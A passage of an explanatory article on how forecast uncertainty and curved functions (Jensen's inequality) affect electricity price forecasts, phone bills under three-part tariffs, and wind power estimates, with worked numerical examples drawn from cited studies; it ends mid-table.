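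The two best figures come from 392 variants, so luck may have improved them slightly, but it cannot explain why every quantile-regression version that covered load, wind and solar output beat the model without quantiles. Wind mattered more than load. With 201 quantiles of wind alone, Expert's RMSE was 25.39, compared with 26.12 for load alone and 26.73 for solar alone.

Historical simulation and conformal prediction barely improved the accuracy of the price forecasts. Uniejewski and Ziel conclude that the quality of the predictive distributions strongly affects this accuracy, but their own quality scores don't fit that conclusion well. *Probabilistic Forecasts of load and RES for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Uniejewski and Ziel, slides, December 2025) gives scores for each method, where lower is better. For residual load, quantile regression scored 0.787, historical simulation 0.795 and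 conformal prediction 0.907. Quantile regression gave far more accurate price forecasts than historical simulation despite scoring only 1% better, while conformal prediction scored 14% worse than historical simulation but gave equally accurate price forecasts.

The difference is easier to explain by the form of the quantiles. Historical simulation and conformal prediction both compute a quantile of residual load by adding a number to the point forecast, while only quantile regression also changes the slope. A linear price model already contains the forecasts of load, wind and solar output, so a historical-simulation quantile gives it no new information except the added number, which changes slowly as the one-year window moves forward.

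### A control with curvature but no uncertainty

Quantiles might help a linear model just by letting it bend. To check this, Uniejewski and Ziel replaced the quantiles with transformed point forecasts of the form

max(point forecast, c),

where c is a quantile of the past year's point forecasts. They call this the ReLU transformation, after the rectified linear unit, which is the name in neural networks for the function max(0, x). If c is 50 GW, the new variable stays at 50 on every day with a forecast below 50 GW and equals the forecast on all other days. Giving it a weight of 5 makes the predicted price rise 5 EUR/MWh faster per gigawatt above 50 GW. With 201 different values of c, the price can follow almost any curve.

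This control uses no past forecast errors, so it separates the benefit of a curved response from any benefit of knowing the uncertainty. For Expert with residual load, the curved response lowered the RMSE by 1.19, and quantile regression lowered it by 2.94. The curved response alone therefore achieves about 40% of the gain from quantile regression, compared with about 17% in the large model.

The remaining gain may not come from accounting for uncertainty. The control rules out the possibility that any flexible curve would do as well, but quantile regression differs from the ReLU variables in more than one way. No version of the model included both, so it is also unknown how much their gains overlap.

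### The average gap is already in the fitted model

In the supply-curve example, the forecaster knows the curve and evaluates it at the point forecast. Expert and the large model are instead fitted to past forecasts and the prices that followed, without access to the curve. Those prices already reflect any uncertainty in the forecasts.

The exponential supply curve from the previous section gives a price of 92 EUR/MWh at a load of 30 GW. If the forecast is 30 GW every day and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 GW, the recorded prices will average 121.9 EUR/MWh. A model fitted to those prices will predict 121.9 without any information about the distribution of load.

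The same holds for any linear model with a free intercept. The penalty in Uniejewski and Ziel's LASSO does not apply to the intercept β₀, so at the minimum the derivative of the squared errors with respect to β₀ is zero:

−2·Σ(actual price − predicted price) = 0.

The errors therefore add up to zero over the 728 training days, so the average predicted price equals the average actual price whatever the shape of the supply curve. This removes the average Jensen gap even without quantiles. A straight line can still predict too low a price at some loads and too high a price at others. The ReLU version largely corrects this too, because its flexible curve approximates the averaged supply curve.

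Möbius and colleagues, by contrast, use a model that calculates prices from plant capacities, fuel costs and other technical data. It is not fitted to past load forecasts, so an error in the load forecast affects the price without being corrected. When they adjusted the official load forecast using the pattern of its past errors, its mean squared error fell by 26%, and the squared error of the price forecasts fell by nearly 15% in hours with high prices. They corrected the point forecast rather than using its distribution, but the result shows how much a bias can matter when no later step in the calculation offsets it.

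Once a fitted model corrects for the average gap, a predictive distribution can correct only the part that varies. Suppose that on the same supply curve the forecast is again 30 GW every day, with a standard deviation of 1.5 GW on half the days and 3 GW on the other half. The expected prices are 98.7 and 121.9 EUR/MWh, respectively. A model that also uses the standard deviation can predict both prices correctly, but one that uses only the point forecast predicts 110.3 every day, which is 11.6 too high on the days with the smaller standard deviation and 11.6 too low on the others.

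The improvement barely lowers the RMSE. In this example, a forecaster who knows the right standard deviation each day still has an RMSE of 79.6, because load errors move the price so much. A forecaster who ignores the changes in spread has an RMSE of 80.5, about 1% higher.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how large the corrections for Jensen's inequality would have to be to explain the improvement in the German test. When a correction removes an error that is unrelated to the errors that remain, the mean squared error falls by the mean square of the correction. For Expert, 26.86² − 23.52² is about 168, so the corrections would need a typical size of 13 EUR/MWh. For the large model the figure is 8 EUR/MWh. Because the models had already absorbed the average Jensen gap, these corrections would have to come from changes in the gap from one day to another. Changes of this size are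 conceivable in 2022, when gas was scarce and prices were extreme, but they seem large for a whole six-year period.

### What straight-line quantiles can add

For the gap to vary in a way that the quantiles can capture, the quantiles must contain something that the point forecast does not. On any single day, each regression quantile is a straight-line function of the point forecast. A weighted sum of such lines is another straight line:

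Σ w(β₀ + β₁x) = (Σ wβ₀) + (Σ wβ₁)x,

where x is the point forecast and w is the weight that the price model gives each quantile. In the wind example, the distance between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles is 0.4 times the forecast. It looks like a measure of uncertainty, but a linear price model that already contains the wind forecast gains nothing from 0.4 times the same number. If β₀ and β₁ were the same on all 728 training days, all 201 lines together would tell the price model nothing new.

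The coefficients do change, because Uniejewski and Ziel re-estimated them every day from the latest year of errors. The lines for wind might be 0.8 and 1.2 times the forecast one year and 0.75 and 1.25 times the next. Adding the quantiles therefore lets both the intercept and the slope of the price model drift. Historical simulation lets only the intercept drift, and it adds very little, so quantile regression probably helps mainly because the slope can drift.

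A drifting slope may reflect real changes in uncertainty, for example as new wind farms change the size of forecast errors. It may also help for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Expert includes the gas price only as a separate term, so a higher gas price raises the predicted electricity price by the same amount at every load. In the supply curves of Carmona and colleagues, the fuel price multiplies the curve, so a higher gas price also makes the electricity price more sensitive to load. Gas prices rose several-fold in 2021 and 2022. A variable whose slope happened to change at about the right time could compensate for this missing effect, even if the variable was unrelated to the spread of load.

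Quantile regression can also make the response nonlinear. Lines with different slopes eventually cross, which would put the 0.9 quantile below the 0.8 quantile, so Uniejewski and Ziel sorted the quantiles each day. After sorting, the top quantile is the highest of all the lines, which is a convex function with kinks, and the bottom quantile is the lowest, which is concave. The added variables can therefore capture some of the same nonlinearity as the ReLU variables.

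The effect of the number of quantiles also casts doubt on uncertainty as the explanation. With quantile regression for residual load, Expert's RMSE fell from 25.78 with 5 quantiles to 24.87 with 21 and 23.92 with 201. Uniejewski and Ziel take this as evidence that a more detailed distribution is more informative, but 21 quantiles already describe most smooth distributions well, and one year contains only about 360 errors for each hour. With historical simulation, going from 5 to 201 quantiles lowered the RMSE only from 26.74 to 26.63. In quantile regression, each additional line has its own drifting slope, so a finer grid adds detail about the distribution and also gives the price model more ways to change over time.

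A simple control could test this explanation by replacing the quantiles with ordinary regressions of actual load on forecast load, refitted each day to several stretches of past data. Their slopes would also drift, but they would all predict the mean load. If they improved the price forecasts as much as the quantiles did, uncertainty would not be the reason for the improvement.

None of these methods uses information about how uncertain a particular day's weather is. Uniejewski and Ziel's quantiles are practically the same for two days with the same wind forecast in the same month, even if one has steady wind and the other has a storm front that might arrive six hours early or late. Weather ensembles can distinguish such days, which are the cases where the Jensen gap should change most while the point forecast stays the same.

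### Why LASSO chose the extreme quantiles

LASSO kept the highest and lowest quantiles far more often than those near the middle. Uniejewski and Ziel infer that rare events, such as very low wind or sudden peaks in demand, have a disproportionate effect on prices. This would fit a convex supply curve, where most of the Jensen gap comes from the upper tail of residual load.

How often LASSO selects a variable is a poor guide to its importance, though. Neighbouring quantiles in the middle of the distribution are nearly identical, so LASSO tends to keep only one, and which one can change from day to day. This spreads the selections over many quantiles and makes each look unimportant. Extreme quantiles have fewer close substitutes, so this affects them less. When Uniejewski and Ziel instead measured contributions to the predicted price, they found that both tails and the middle contributed, in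 shares that varied over the day.

The most extreme quantiles have probability levels of 1/728 and 727/728, but each regression uses only about 360 days. The line fitted for the lowest quantile must therefore lie on or below every observation of the past year, and two days normally determine its position. It tends to stay the same until a more extreme day occurs or one of those two days drops out of the one-year window, and then it jumps. In the price model's training data, such a line can distinguish one period from another. LASSO may select it for its information about rare events, or because it lets the model treat 2022 differently from 2021.

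The gains were small from 1:00 to 6:00 and reached roughly 10% around midday and in the last three hours of the day. Uniejewski and Ziel take this to mean that information about uncertainty helps most when the system is under stress. That explanation doesn't fit late evening well, since demand is usually falling by then. Another reason is that the last known price is from midnight, so it predicts the next few hours better than the following evening. Any useful new variable would therefore have more room to improve the forecasts later in the day.

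### Which uncertainty affects the price

The quantiles describe how far actual load, wind and solar output may differ from the official forecast. But the day-ahead price depends on bids submitted to the exchange, EPEX SPOT, by noon on the day before delivery, so wind that nobody foresaw by then cannot affect the price.

Bidders may not use the official forecasts. European Union rules require TSOs to publish the load forecast at least two hours before the day-ahead market closes, but allow them until 18:00 to publish the wind and solar forecasts. Bidders therefore need their own forecasts. A price forecaster who has only the official numbers is uncertain both about how the bidders' forecasts differ from the official ones and about how the actual values will differ from the bidders' forecasts.

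How much each kind matters depends on how producers bid. Suppose errors in forecasting residual load have a standard deviation of 3 GW for the official forecast and 2.8 GW for the bidders' better forecast. If the bidders' errors are unrelated to the difference between the two forecasts, that difference has a standard deviation of √(3² − 2.8²), or about 1.1 GW. If everyone offers their expected output, only this 1.1 GW affects the auction price. On the supply curve with a plug-in price of 92 EUR/MWh, the expected auction price is then about 95 EUR/MWh. If traders instead push the auction price up to the expected later price, as in Keutz's model, the full 3 GW affects it, and the expected price is 121.9 EUR/MWh. The quantiles in the German test measure the full spread, which may be far larger than the part that affects the auction price.

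Evidence on whether better point forecasts improve price predictions is mixed. Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron (2019), in *Enhancing load, wind and solar generation forecasts*, improved the official German forecasts with simple regressions and used them to predict prices. This made predictions of intraday prices more accurate but not those of day-ahead prices, as one would expect if the errors in the official forecasts become known only after the auction. The version published in 2021, however, reported gains in both markets.

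The intraday market is a better place to look for the Jensen gap, because errors in the wind and solar forecasts move prices there directly. *The Impact of Renewable Energy Forecasts on Intraday Electricity Prices* (2019) approximates the intraday supply curve by shifting the day-ahead curve by the forecast error. In its stylised example, a 2,500 MW error changes the price by different amounts at low and high demand, because the curve's slope differs between the two.

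Uniejewski and Ziel's results are good evidence that quantile-regression variables improve linear forecasts of German day-ahead prices, but weak evidence that the improvement comes from correcting for Jensen's inequality. The fitted models already accounted for the average Jensen gap, and the quantiles varied from day to day almost entirely with the point forecast and the calendar. Some of the gain may still come from changes in the gap, but the test cannot separate these from changes over time in how prices respond to load.

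Ghelasi, Browell and Ziel (2025), in *A probabilistic merit order for electricity price forecasting*, use a more direct method. They draw random values of load, wind and solar output, plant availability and fuel prices from predictive distributions, then use a merit-order curve to find the German day-ahead price for each draw. Their model's RMSE was 25.81 EUR/MWh, against 29.19 for a statistical model that predicts the price distribution without a supply curve. These figures are not comparable with Uniejewski and Ziel's, which come from a different test. They also don't measure the Jensen gap, because the two models differ in much more than their treatment of uncertainty. Measuring the gap would require using the same supply curve twice, once with the point forecasts as inputs and once averaging the prices over the draws.

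## Phone plans with an included allowance

The German test could not isolate the Jensen gap because its price models contained no supply curve. Phone bills are simpler because the contract states the pricing formula exactly, and the only uncertain input is how much the customer will use the phone. Many contracts have a three-part tariff: a fixed monthly fee, an allowance of minutes at no extra charge, and a steep price for each minute beyond the allowance. Grubb (2009), in *Selling to Overconfident Consumers*, gives 35 to 45 cents as the typical price of an extra minute in the United States, and notes that car leases with a mileage allowance work the same way.

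A customer who uses x minutes pays

F + p·max(0, x − A),

where F is the monthly fee, A the allowance and p the price of an extra minute. The bill stays flat up to A and then rises in a straight line, so it is a convex function of use with a kink at A. Uncertainty about use therefore raises the expected bill, unless use is certain to stay on one side of the kink. The second-order formula is no help here, because the bill bends only at the kink.

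### The expected charge for extra minutes

Let use be normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write it as μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. Define

d = (μ − A)/σ,

the number of standard deviations by which mean use exceeds the allowance. The customer goes over the allowance when z is greater than −d, and the excess is then (μ − A) + σz.

The expected excess is the average of this expression, with all other months counted as zero. The constant part contributes (μ − A)Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. By symmetry, this is also the probability that z is above −d. For the other part, let φ be the standard normal density. The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) from −d upwards is φ(−d), which equals φ(d). Adding the two parts gives

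expected excess = σφ(d) + (μ − A)Φ(d).

Suppose a customer's forecast is 450 minutes, the allowance is 500 and extra minutes cost 40 cents. The plug-in charge is zero. If σ is 100 minutes, d is −0.5 and the expected excess is

100 × 0.3521 − 50 × 0.3085 = 19.8 minutes,

which costs $7.91 a month. The customer pays nothing extra in 69% of months and an average of about $26 in the other 31%. Zero is the median charge, so the plug-in prediction is right in most months and still too low on average.

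The table gives the expected charge for other forecasts, with the same allowance and price.

| Forecast use | Plug-in charge | Expected charge, σ = 50 | Expected charge, σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 minutes | $0 | $0.01 | $1.17 |
| 450 minutes | $0 | $1.67 | $7.91 |
| 500 minutes | $0 | $7.98 | $15.96 |
| 550 minutes | $20 | $21.67 | $27.91 |
| 650 minutes | $60 | $60.01 | $61.17 |

The gap is largest when the forecast equals the allowance, and it is the same size whether the forecast is 50 minutes below the allowance or 50 minutes above it. The plug-in prediction is safe to use for customers who almost always stay under the allowance or almost always exceed it.

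### Customers who underestimate the spread

Suppose the customer is right about the mean of 450 minutes but believes that σ is 50 when it is 100. They expect to pay $1.67 a month for extra minutes but actually pay $7.91 on average. The difference is about $75 a year.

The mistake costs less than that surprise, and its cost depends on the other plans available. Suppose a plan with 700 minutes costs $5 more a month. Its expected charge for extra minutes is only 8 cents when σ is 100, so it saves $7.83 in expected charges, and the customer should take it. A customer who believes σ is 50 expects to save only $1.67 and keeps the smaller plan. The false belief therefore costs $2.83 a month, or $34 a year.

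Internet customers with three-part tariffs partly account for this risk. Their expected bills rise with the variation in their use, so they tend to choose plans with large allowances. The uncertainty still reduces their benefit from the service and increases the provider's revenue.

Customers' beliefs about the spread also affect how much they call. An extra minute costs 40 cents if the month ends above the allowance and nothing if it ends below, so its expected cost is 40 cents times Φ(d). That is 12.3 cents when σ is 100, but a customer who believes σ is 50 calculates 6.3 cents. If this customer does not keep track of minutes, they will make calls that are worth 8 cents a minute to them but cost 12.3 cents a minute on average.

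Psychologists have found that people underestimate uncertainty in many kinds of forecast. In a typical experiment that Grubb describes, participants estimate a quantity, such as the distance from England to Australia, and give a range that they are 98% sure contains it. The true answer falls outside the range 30% to 40% of the time. If their errors are normally distributed around zero, these ranges are only 36% to 45% as wide as they should be. Believing in a spread of 50 minutes when the true spread is 100 would be a slightly milder mistake.

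Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for this error and for a different one. *Overconfident Consumers in the Marketplace* (Grubb, 2015) separates overprecision, giving too narrow a range around a forecast, from overoptimism, overestimating one's abilities or prospects. Overoptimism can move the forecast itself. In *An experimental analysis of overconfidence in tariff choice* (2020), participants chose between paying per use and paying a flat rate, and overconfident participants underestimated how much they would use. Their error was in the mean, so it would bias the predicted bill even under a linear tariff.

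### Why companies offer these tariffs

Grubb argues that companies offer three-part tariffs because customers underestimate how much their own use varies. In his example, serving a customer costs the company $50 plus 5 cents a minute. Customers value each minute at 45 cents until they have made all the calls they want, and further minutes are worth nothing. A third of customers will want 100 minutes, a third 400 and a third 700, but no customer knows which amount they will want when signing the contract.

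If customers know these probabilities, the company can do no better than to charge 5 cents for every minute and make its profit from the monthly fee. Suppose instead that every customer feels certain of wanting 400 minutes, which is the correct mean but ignores the variation. The company's best tariff then includes 400 free minutes and charges 45 cents for each extra minute. Customers expect to pay nothing for extra minutes, but a third of them use 300 and pay $135 each. The company therefore collects an average of $45 per customer, which is the Jensen gap of the tariff.

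The company exploits the false belief in both parts of the tariff. Customers are sure they will use minutes 100 to 400, so they expect removing the 5-cent price per minute to save them $15, and they will accept a monthly fee that is $15 higher. The company gives up only $10 per customer on average, because a third of customers never use those minutes. Customers are also sure they won't use minutes 400 to 700, so they don't mind a higher price there. Raising it from 5 to 45 cents brings the company an extra $40 per customer on average.

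How much customers lose depends on competition. A monopolist can charge a monthly fee of $180, so customers pay $225 on average for calls worth $180 to them. Competing companies would have to cut the fee to $25, and the average bill would be $70, the same as with correct beliefs and a price of 5 cents a minute. But bills would vary far more, with two-thirds of customers paying $25 and the rest $160, instead of $55, $70 and $85.

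In Grubb's model, companies offer free minutes followed by expensive ones only if customers underestimate both the chance of using very little and the chance of using a lot. Misjudging the mean alone leads to different prices. If customers systematically underestimate their use, companies charge at least the marginal cost for every minute. If customers systematically overestimate it, companies charge between zero and marginal cost for every minute.

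### Evidence from student phone bills

Grubb tested this explanation on 32,852 monthly bills from 2,332 student accounts, covering February 2002 to June 2005. A large US university managed the accounts for a national phone company. Students could choose one of several three-part tariffs or a plan with a small monthly fee and a constant price per minute.

On plans with an allowance, 19% of bills included charges for extra minutes. These charges averaged more than twice the monthly fee when they occurred, and they made up 23% of revenue. On the three most popular of these plans, average use was only 64% of the allowance, so applying the tariff to average use would predict no charges for extra minutes.

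The same three plans provide a rough test of the normal formula. Use had a mean of 64% of the allowance and a standard deviation of 49%, across both customers and months. From these figures, the formula predicts that customers will exceed the allowance in 23% of months, with an expected excess of 6.6% of the allowance across all months. Customers actually exceeded it in 17% of months, by an average of 45% of the allowance, which makes an average excess of 7.8% across all months. The normal distribution therefore predicts too many small excesses and too few large ones. It also assigns a probability of about 10% to negative use. To forecast bills, it would be better to apply the tariff to a customer's use in each past month and average the results.

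The main rival explanation is price discrimination, in which companies use different plans to separate customers who all have correct beliefs. Suppose undergraduates call a lot during term and hardly at all on holiday, while graduate students always call a moderate amount. A monopolist could charge undergraduates a high monthly fee plus 5 cents for every minute. It could offer graduate students a cheaper plan with some free minutes and a steep price beyond them, which would deter undergraduates because they call so much during term.

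If this explanation is right, bills should show more months of very low usage for customers on a larger plan than for customers on a smaller one. Grubb found the reverse. Customers on the smallest of the three plans used less than its allowance 79% of the time, while customers on the next plan up used less than that amount only 60% of the time. This is strong evidence against that form of price discrimination, though it does not directly measure what customers believed.

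Grubb used students' plan choices as evidence of what they believed about their future use. The plan with the smallest allowance was cheaper than the constant-price plan only if use fell between 48% and 120% of the allowance. Students who chose it presumably expected to stay in that range, but about half of the bills showed use outside it. Of the 92 customers who chose this plan from the autumn 2002 menu, 65% would have paid less on the constant-price plan.

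These customers lost money in both low-use and high-use months. Low-use months made up 56% of their bills and high-use months only 16%. But averaged over all their bills, the constant-price plan would have saved them 20% of the monthly fee from the low-use months and 30% from the high-use months. The allowance plan was cheaper in the remaining months, which reduced the total saving to 42%.

Some of these losses are bad luck, since even a sensible choice can turn out badly. But luck is a poor explanation for the average result, because the 92 customers would have saved an average of 19% of the monthly fee if they had all taken the constant-price plan. The evidence is weaker for the next plan up. Half of its customers would have saved money by switching, but the average saving across all of them was 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

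### Errors in the mean and errors in the spread

Losses in both directions do not show that customers underestimate how much their use varies from month to month. Some may simply have overestimated their average use while others underestimated it. Grubb (2012), in *Dynamic Nonlinear Pricing*, therefore writes a customer's demand for calls in a given month as

customer's own average + variation in that month.

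New customers are uncertain about both their average usage and how far each month will deviate from it. If the standard deviation is 80 minutes for the average and 60 minutes for the monthly variation, and the two are independent, the total standard deviation is √(80² + 60²) = 100 minutes. A customer can underestimate either part. Experience gradually removes uncertainty about the average, but the monthly variation remains.

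In *Cellular Service Demand*, a draft from October 2011, Grubb and Osborne estimated both errors from the university's accounts for 2002 to 2004. Students with an allowance exceeded it 16% of the time. Grubb and Osborne inferred what students expected from their choice of plan, what they wanted from their calls, and how fast they learned from their later changes of plan. They estimated that students underestimated their uncertainty about their own average usage by 82% and the monthly variation by 47%. If these percentages apply to the standard deviations of 80 and 60 minutes, the customer believes the total standard deviation is about 35 minutes instead of 100 and expects to pay about 50 cents a month for extra minutes instead of $7.91.

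The students also made two errors about the mean. They underestimated, on average, how much they would want to call. They also reacted too strongly to what they knew about themselves, so those who chose the largest plans would have done better with smaller ones, and those who chose the smallest with larger ones.

In this draft, underestimating uncertainty cost each student about $29 a year, and errors about the mean cost another $20. *Cellular service demand*, a set of slides from November (Grubb and Osborne, 2011), gives the split in monthly bills. The average bill was $41.37. It fell to $37.96 without the errors about variance and to $36.30 without any bias, so the errors about variance accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction. The annual costs split differently because a lower bill can also mean fewer useful calls.

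Any such split depends on which error one corrects first. Suppose the customer with a true mean of 450 minutes and a true spread of 100 believes the mean is 420 and the spread is 50. They expect to pay $0.46 for extra minutes, which is $7.45 too little. Correcting the mean first raises the expected charge by $1.20, and correcting the spread then adds $6.25. In the other order, correcting the spread adds $4.34 and correcting the mean adds $3.10. The mean matters more in the second case because a larger spread makes it more likely that an additional minute will fall beyond the allowance.

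Customers who are too sure of their estimate of average usage also give too little weight to each new bill, so they are slow to discover that the estimate is wrong. According to the slides, students corrected about 20% of their error about the mean within a year, compared with 70% if they had judged their uncertainty correctly. Underestimating uncertainty therefore indirectly causes part of the cost of a wrong mean.

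Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, put the cost of underestimating the variance of future calling at $76 a year, much more than the $29 in the 2011 draft. Its similarity to the $75 surprise in the worked example is a coincidence, since that figure measures an unexpected charge and not the cost of a bad choice. The large change between versions suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the details of the model, and the draft's ratio of 29 to 20 may be just as sensitive. The estimated cost of underestimating variance is still substantial in both versions.

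### Usage alerts and the response of companies

The formula for the expected charge assumes that customers do not change their behaviour as they approach the allowance. If they kept track of their minutes and stopped in time, they would pay less, and many months would end with use at or just below the limit. Grubb and Osborne found no such cluster. Their records of individual calls also showed no sign that students called less near the end of the month after using many minutes earlier. The students could not easily look up how many minutes they had used, so the result may not hold for other customers. Researchers found that Chinese customers who could check their balance adjusted their calls to it.

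In 2011, US phone companies agreed with the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, to alert customers who had used up their allowance. An alert benefits a customer by less than it reduces the bill, because the customer also gives up some calls. In the example with 19.8 expected extra minutes, suppose half of those minutes are worth 20 cents each to the customer and the other half are worth more than the 40-cent charge. A customer who receives an alert gives up the first half, saving $3.96 a month in charges but losing calls worth $1.98.

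Grubb and Osborne estimated that, with prices held fixed, alerts would have cut revenue by 8% and benefited the average student by about $21 a year. If the students had had no biases, the benefit would have been less than $2.

However, companies can recover the lost revenue by raising monthly fees. Suppose each minute costs 5 cents to supply and competition keeps profits unchanged. In the example, the company loses $3.96 in revenue and saves $0.49 in costs, so it raises the fee by about $3.46. The customer gained only $1.98 from the alert, so they end up $1.48 worse off. This happens because the alert stopped calls that were worth 20 cents a minute to the customer and cost only 5 cents to supply.

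Grubb and Osborne predict in the published version of their paper that alerts in 2002 to 2004 would have made the average customer $33 a year worse off after companies adjusted their prices. If customers had not been overconfident, alerts would have had little or no effect. According to the 2011 draft, this is because companies would then have had no reason to offer free minutes followed by a steep price, so there would have been no limit to warn customers about. University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings* reports that about 20% of users on plans costing $35 to $55 paid roughly $20 a month for extra use, which gives an idea of how much companies earned from these charges.

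Jiang (2014) used nationally representative data covering all US carriers and reached a different conclusion about the average customer. She predicted that alerts would lead companies to raise monthly fees by 39% to 45% and cut the price of extra minutes by 57% to 63%. Most customers would lose, but heavy users would gain so much that the average effect would be positive. The students in Grubb and Osborne's data all used one carrier and were more alike, so their bills contain less information about how customers differ.

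In the worked example, the same price change can help some customers and hurt others. If the monthly fee is $40, changes near the middle of Jiang's ranges would raise it by 42%, or $16.80, and cut the price of an extra minute by 60%, from 40 to 16 cents. With use unchanged and a spread of 100 minutes, a customer who averages 450 minutes saves $4.75 on extra minutes and loses overall, while one who averages 650 minutes saves $36.70 and gains.

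## Wind speed turned into wind power

A phone tariff bends only upward, so uncertainty can only raise the expected bill. A wind turbine's power curve, which gives its output at each wind speed, bends upward at low speeds and downward at high ones. Putting a mean wind speed into it therefore predicts too little power on some days and too much on others.

The curve bends upward because the mass of air passing through the rotor each second is proportional to the wind speed v, and each kilogram carries a kinetic energy of ½v². The power in the wind is therefore proportional to v³, so doubling the speed gives eight times the power. A turbine produces nothing below its cut-in speed, then roughly follows the cubic until it levels off at its rated power, the most it is designed to deliver. It shuts down at the cut-out speed to avoid damage. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's AI weather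 model, uses a standard curve for a 2 MW turbine that starts at 3 m/s, reaches full output at 14 m/s and drops to zero at 25 m/s.

### The cubic part

Suppose the wind speed is μ + e, where the error e averages zero and is symmetric. Expanding the cube gives

(μ + e)³ = μ³ + 3μ²e + 3μe² + e³.

The second and fourth terms average to zero, so the expected cube is μ³ + 3μσ². For a forecast of 7 m/s, the expected power is 6% above the plug-in prediction if the standard deviation is 1 m/s, and 24% above if it is 2 m/s.

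The gap is much larger for someone who estimates a site's yearly energy from its average wind speed, because speeds vary far more over a year than around a day-ahead forecast. Engineers often describe the yearly variation with a Rayleigh distribution, which has the density

(v/s²)·exp(−v²/2s²) for v ≥ 0,

where s sets the scale. The mean of v is the integral of v²/s² times the exponential, and the mean of v³ is the integral of v⁴/s² times the same exponential. Both are half of a familiar integral for a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s, whose second and fourth moments are s² and 3s⁴. This gives

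E[v] = s√(π/2) and E[v³] = 3s³√(π/2).

If wind speeds at a site follow a Rayleigh distribution, the mean of the cubed speed is 3/(π/2) = 6/π, or about 1.91, times the cube of the mean speed. The wind there carries about 91% more energy over the year than a steady wind of the same average speed.

### Where the gap changes sign

A turbine cannot use all of this extra energy, because its output levels off. A simple S-shaped curve shows the effect. Let a 2 MW turbine produce

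P(v) = 2,000·Φ((v − 9)/2) kilowatts,

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. The curve is convex below 9 m/s and concave above, and it bends most sharply at 7 and 11 m/s. It leaves out the cut-out.

This shape has an exact expected outcome. Φ((v − 9)/2) is the probability that a normal variable T, with mean 9 and standard deviation 2, is below v. If the wind speed V is itself normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and independent of T, the expected output is 2,000 times the probability that T − V is negative. That difference is normal with mean 9 − μ and variance 4 + σ², so

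E[P(V)] = 2,000·Φ((μ − 9)/√(4 + σ²)).

Uncertainty therefore makes the curve less steep without moving its midpoint. The table gives the output in kilowatts.

| Mean wind speed | Plug-in prediction | Expected, σ = 1 m/s | Expected, σ = 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 46 | 74 | 157 |
| 7 m/s | 317 | 371 | 480 |
| 9 m/s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11 m/s | 1,683 | 1,629 | 1,520 |
| 13 m/s | 1,954 | 1,926 | 1,843 |

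The gap is positive at 7 m/s, zero at 9 m/s and negative at 11 m/s. A forecaster who checks only the average error over a year may miss it, because the errors on calm and windy days partly cancel.

The same reversal appears in yearly energy estimates. With Rayleigh-distributed speeds averaging 7 m/s, the turbine produces 596 kW on average, compared with 317 kW in a steady 7 m/s wind. At a windier site averaging 10 m/s, it produces about 1,050 kW if it shuts down at 25 m/s, compared with 1,383 kW in a steady 10 m/s wind.

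*Spatio-temporal estimation of wind speed and wind power using machine learning* (2021) uses a similar S-shaped curve, the logistic function, and estimates expected power with the second-order formula. The formula works for small spreads. On the curve above, at 11 m/s, it gives a gap of −60 kW when σ is 1 m/s, close to the exact −54 kW. When σ is 2 m/s, it gives −242 kW, but the exact gap is −162 kW. The formula overcorrects because it approximates the curve with one that keeps bending downward, while the actual curve flattens out.

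Output drops abruptly to zero at the cut-out speed, so neither the formula nor the sign rule applies there. With a spread of 2 m/s and a cut-out at 25 m/s, a forecast of 24 m/s gives a plug-in prediction of 2,000 kW and an expected output of 1,383 kW. A forecast of 26 m/s gives a plug-in prediction of zero and an expected output of 617 kW. Storms strong enough to shut turbines down are known to produce the largest errors in day-ahead wind power forecasts, according to Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*.

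### One wind speed for a whole farm

Forecasters often predict one average wind speed for a wind farm, convert it to power and multiply by the number of turbines. This treats the farm as one "super-turbine", although wind speed varies between turbines because of hills, local weather and the wakes of other turbines. McCandless and Haupt (2019), in *The super-turbine wind power conversion paradox*, measured the resulting error, first in a simulation and then at a real farm.

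One study simulated a farm of 100 turbines of 2 MW each. For every average speed from 6 to 13 m/s, it drew the turbines' wind speeds 1,000 times from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, then repeated the draws with 2 m/s. It compared the power at the average speed with the average of the turbines' outputs, using a smooth power curve fitted to data for a Vestas turbine.

The super-turbine method predicted too little power at average speeds up to 8 m/s and too much from 9 m/s upward. The largest error, at 11 m/s, was an overestimate of about 61 kW per turbine with the smaller spread and 166 kW with the larger one, or 3% and 8% of the turbine's capacity. For the whole farm, these errors add up to more than 6 and 16 MW. The simple curve above gives 54 and 162 kW at the same speed. Doubling the spread less than tripled the error in the simulation, again because the curve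 flattens near rated power.

The real farm was Shagaya in Kuwait, which has five 2 MW turbines on flat desert. McCandless and Haupt used ten-minute records from September 2017 to May 2018 and kept 23,679 after removing missing data and apparent shutdowns. The wind speed averaged about 7 m/s, with a standard deviation between turbines of only 0.26 m/s. The two conversions differed by an average of 2.63 kW per turbine. This roughly matches theory, since the second-order formula gives at most 4 kW for that spread on the simple curve.

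Both conversions missed the measured power by far more, with a mean absolute error of 68.83 kW per turbine for the super-turbine method and 68.52 kW for separate conversion. Most of this error is not a Jensen effect, because converting each turbine separately removes the Jensen effect caused by differences between turbines, and it lowered the error by only 0.31 kW. McCandless and Haupt nevertheless present the 68 kW as similar to their simulated results.

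Other causes can easily produce an error of this size. The wind gauges sit behind the blades, which disturb the air the gauges measure, and manufacturers' power curves are based on ideal conditions. McCandless and Haupt mention both problems.

### What the random forest corrected

McCandless and Haupt then trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict power from the farm's average wind speed, the spread between turbines and the super-turbine prediction. In the simulation with a spread of 1 m/s, the forest reduced the error to between 0.51 and 2.42 kW per turbine. It gave no substantial improvement at 9 m/s, where the gap was already only about 2 kW. The test was easy because they trained a separate forest for each average speed, so the gap hardly varied within each dataset. Subtracting a constant would probably have worked nearly as well.

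At Shagaya they tried several sets of inputs:

| Method and inputs | Mean absolute error, kW per turbine |
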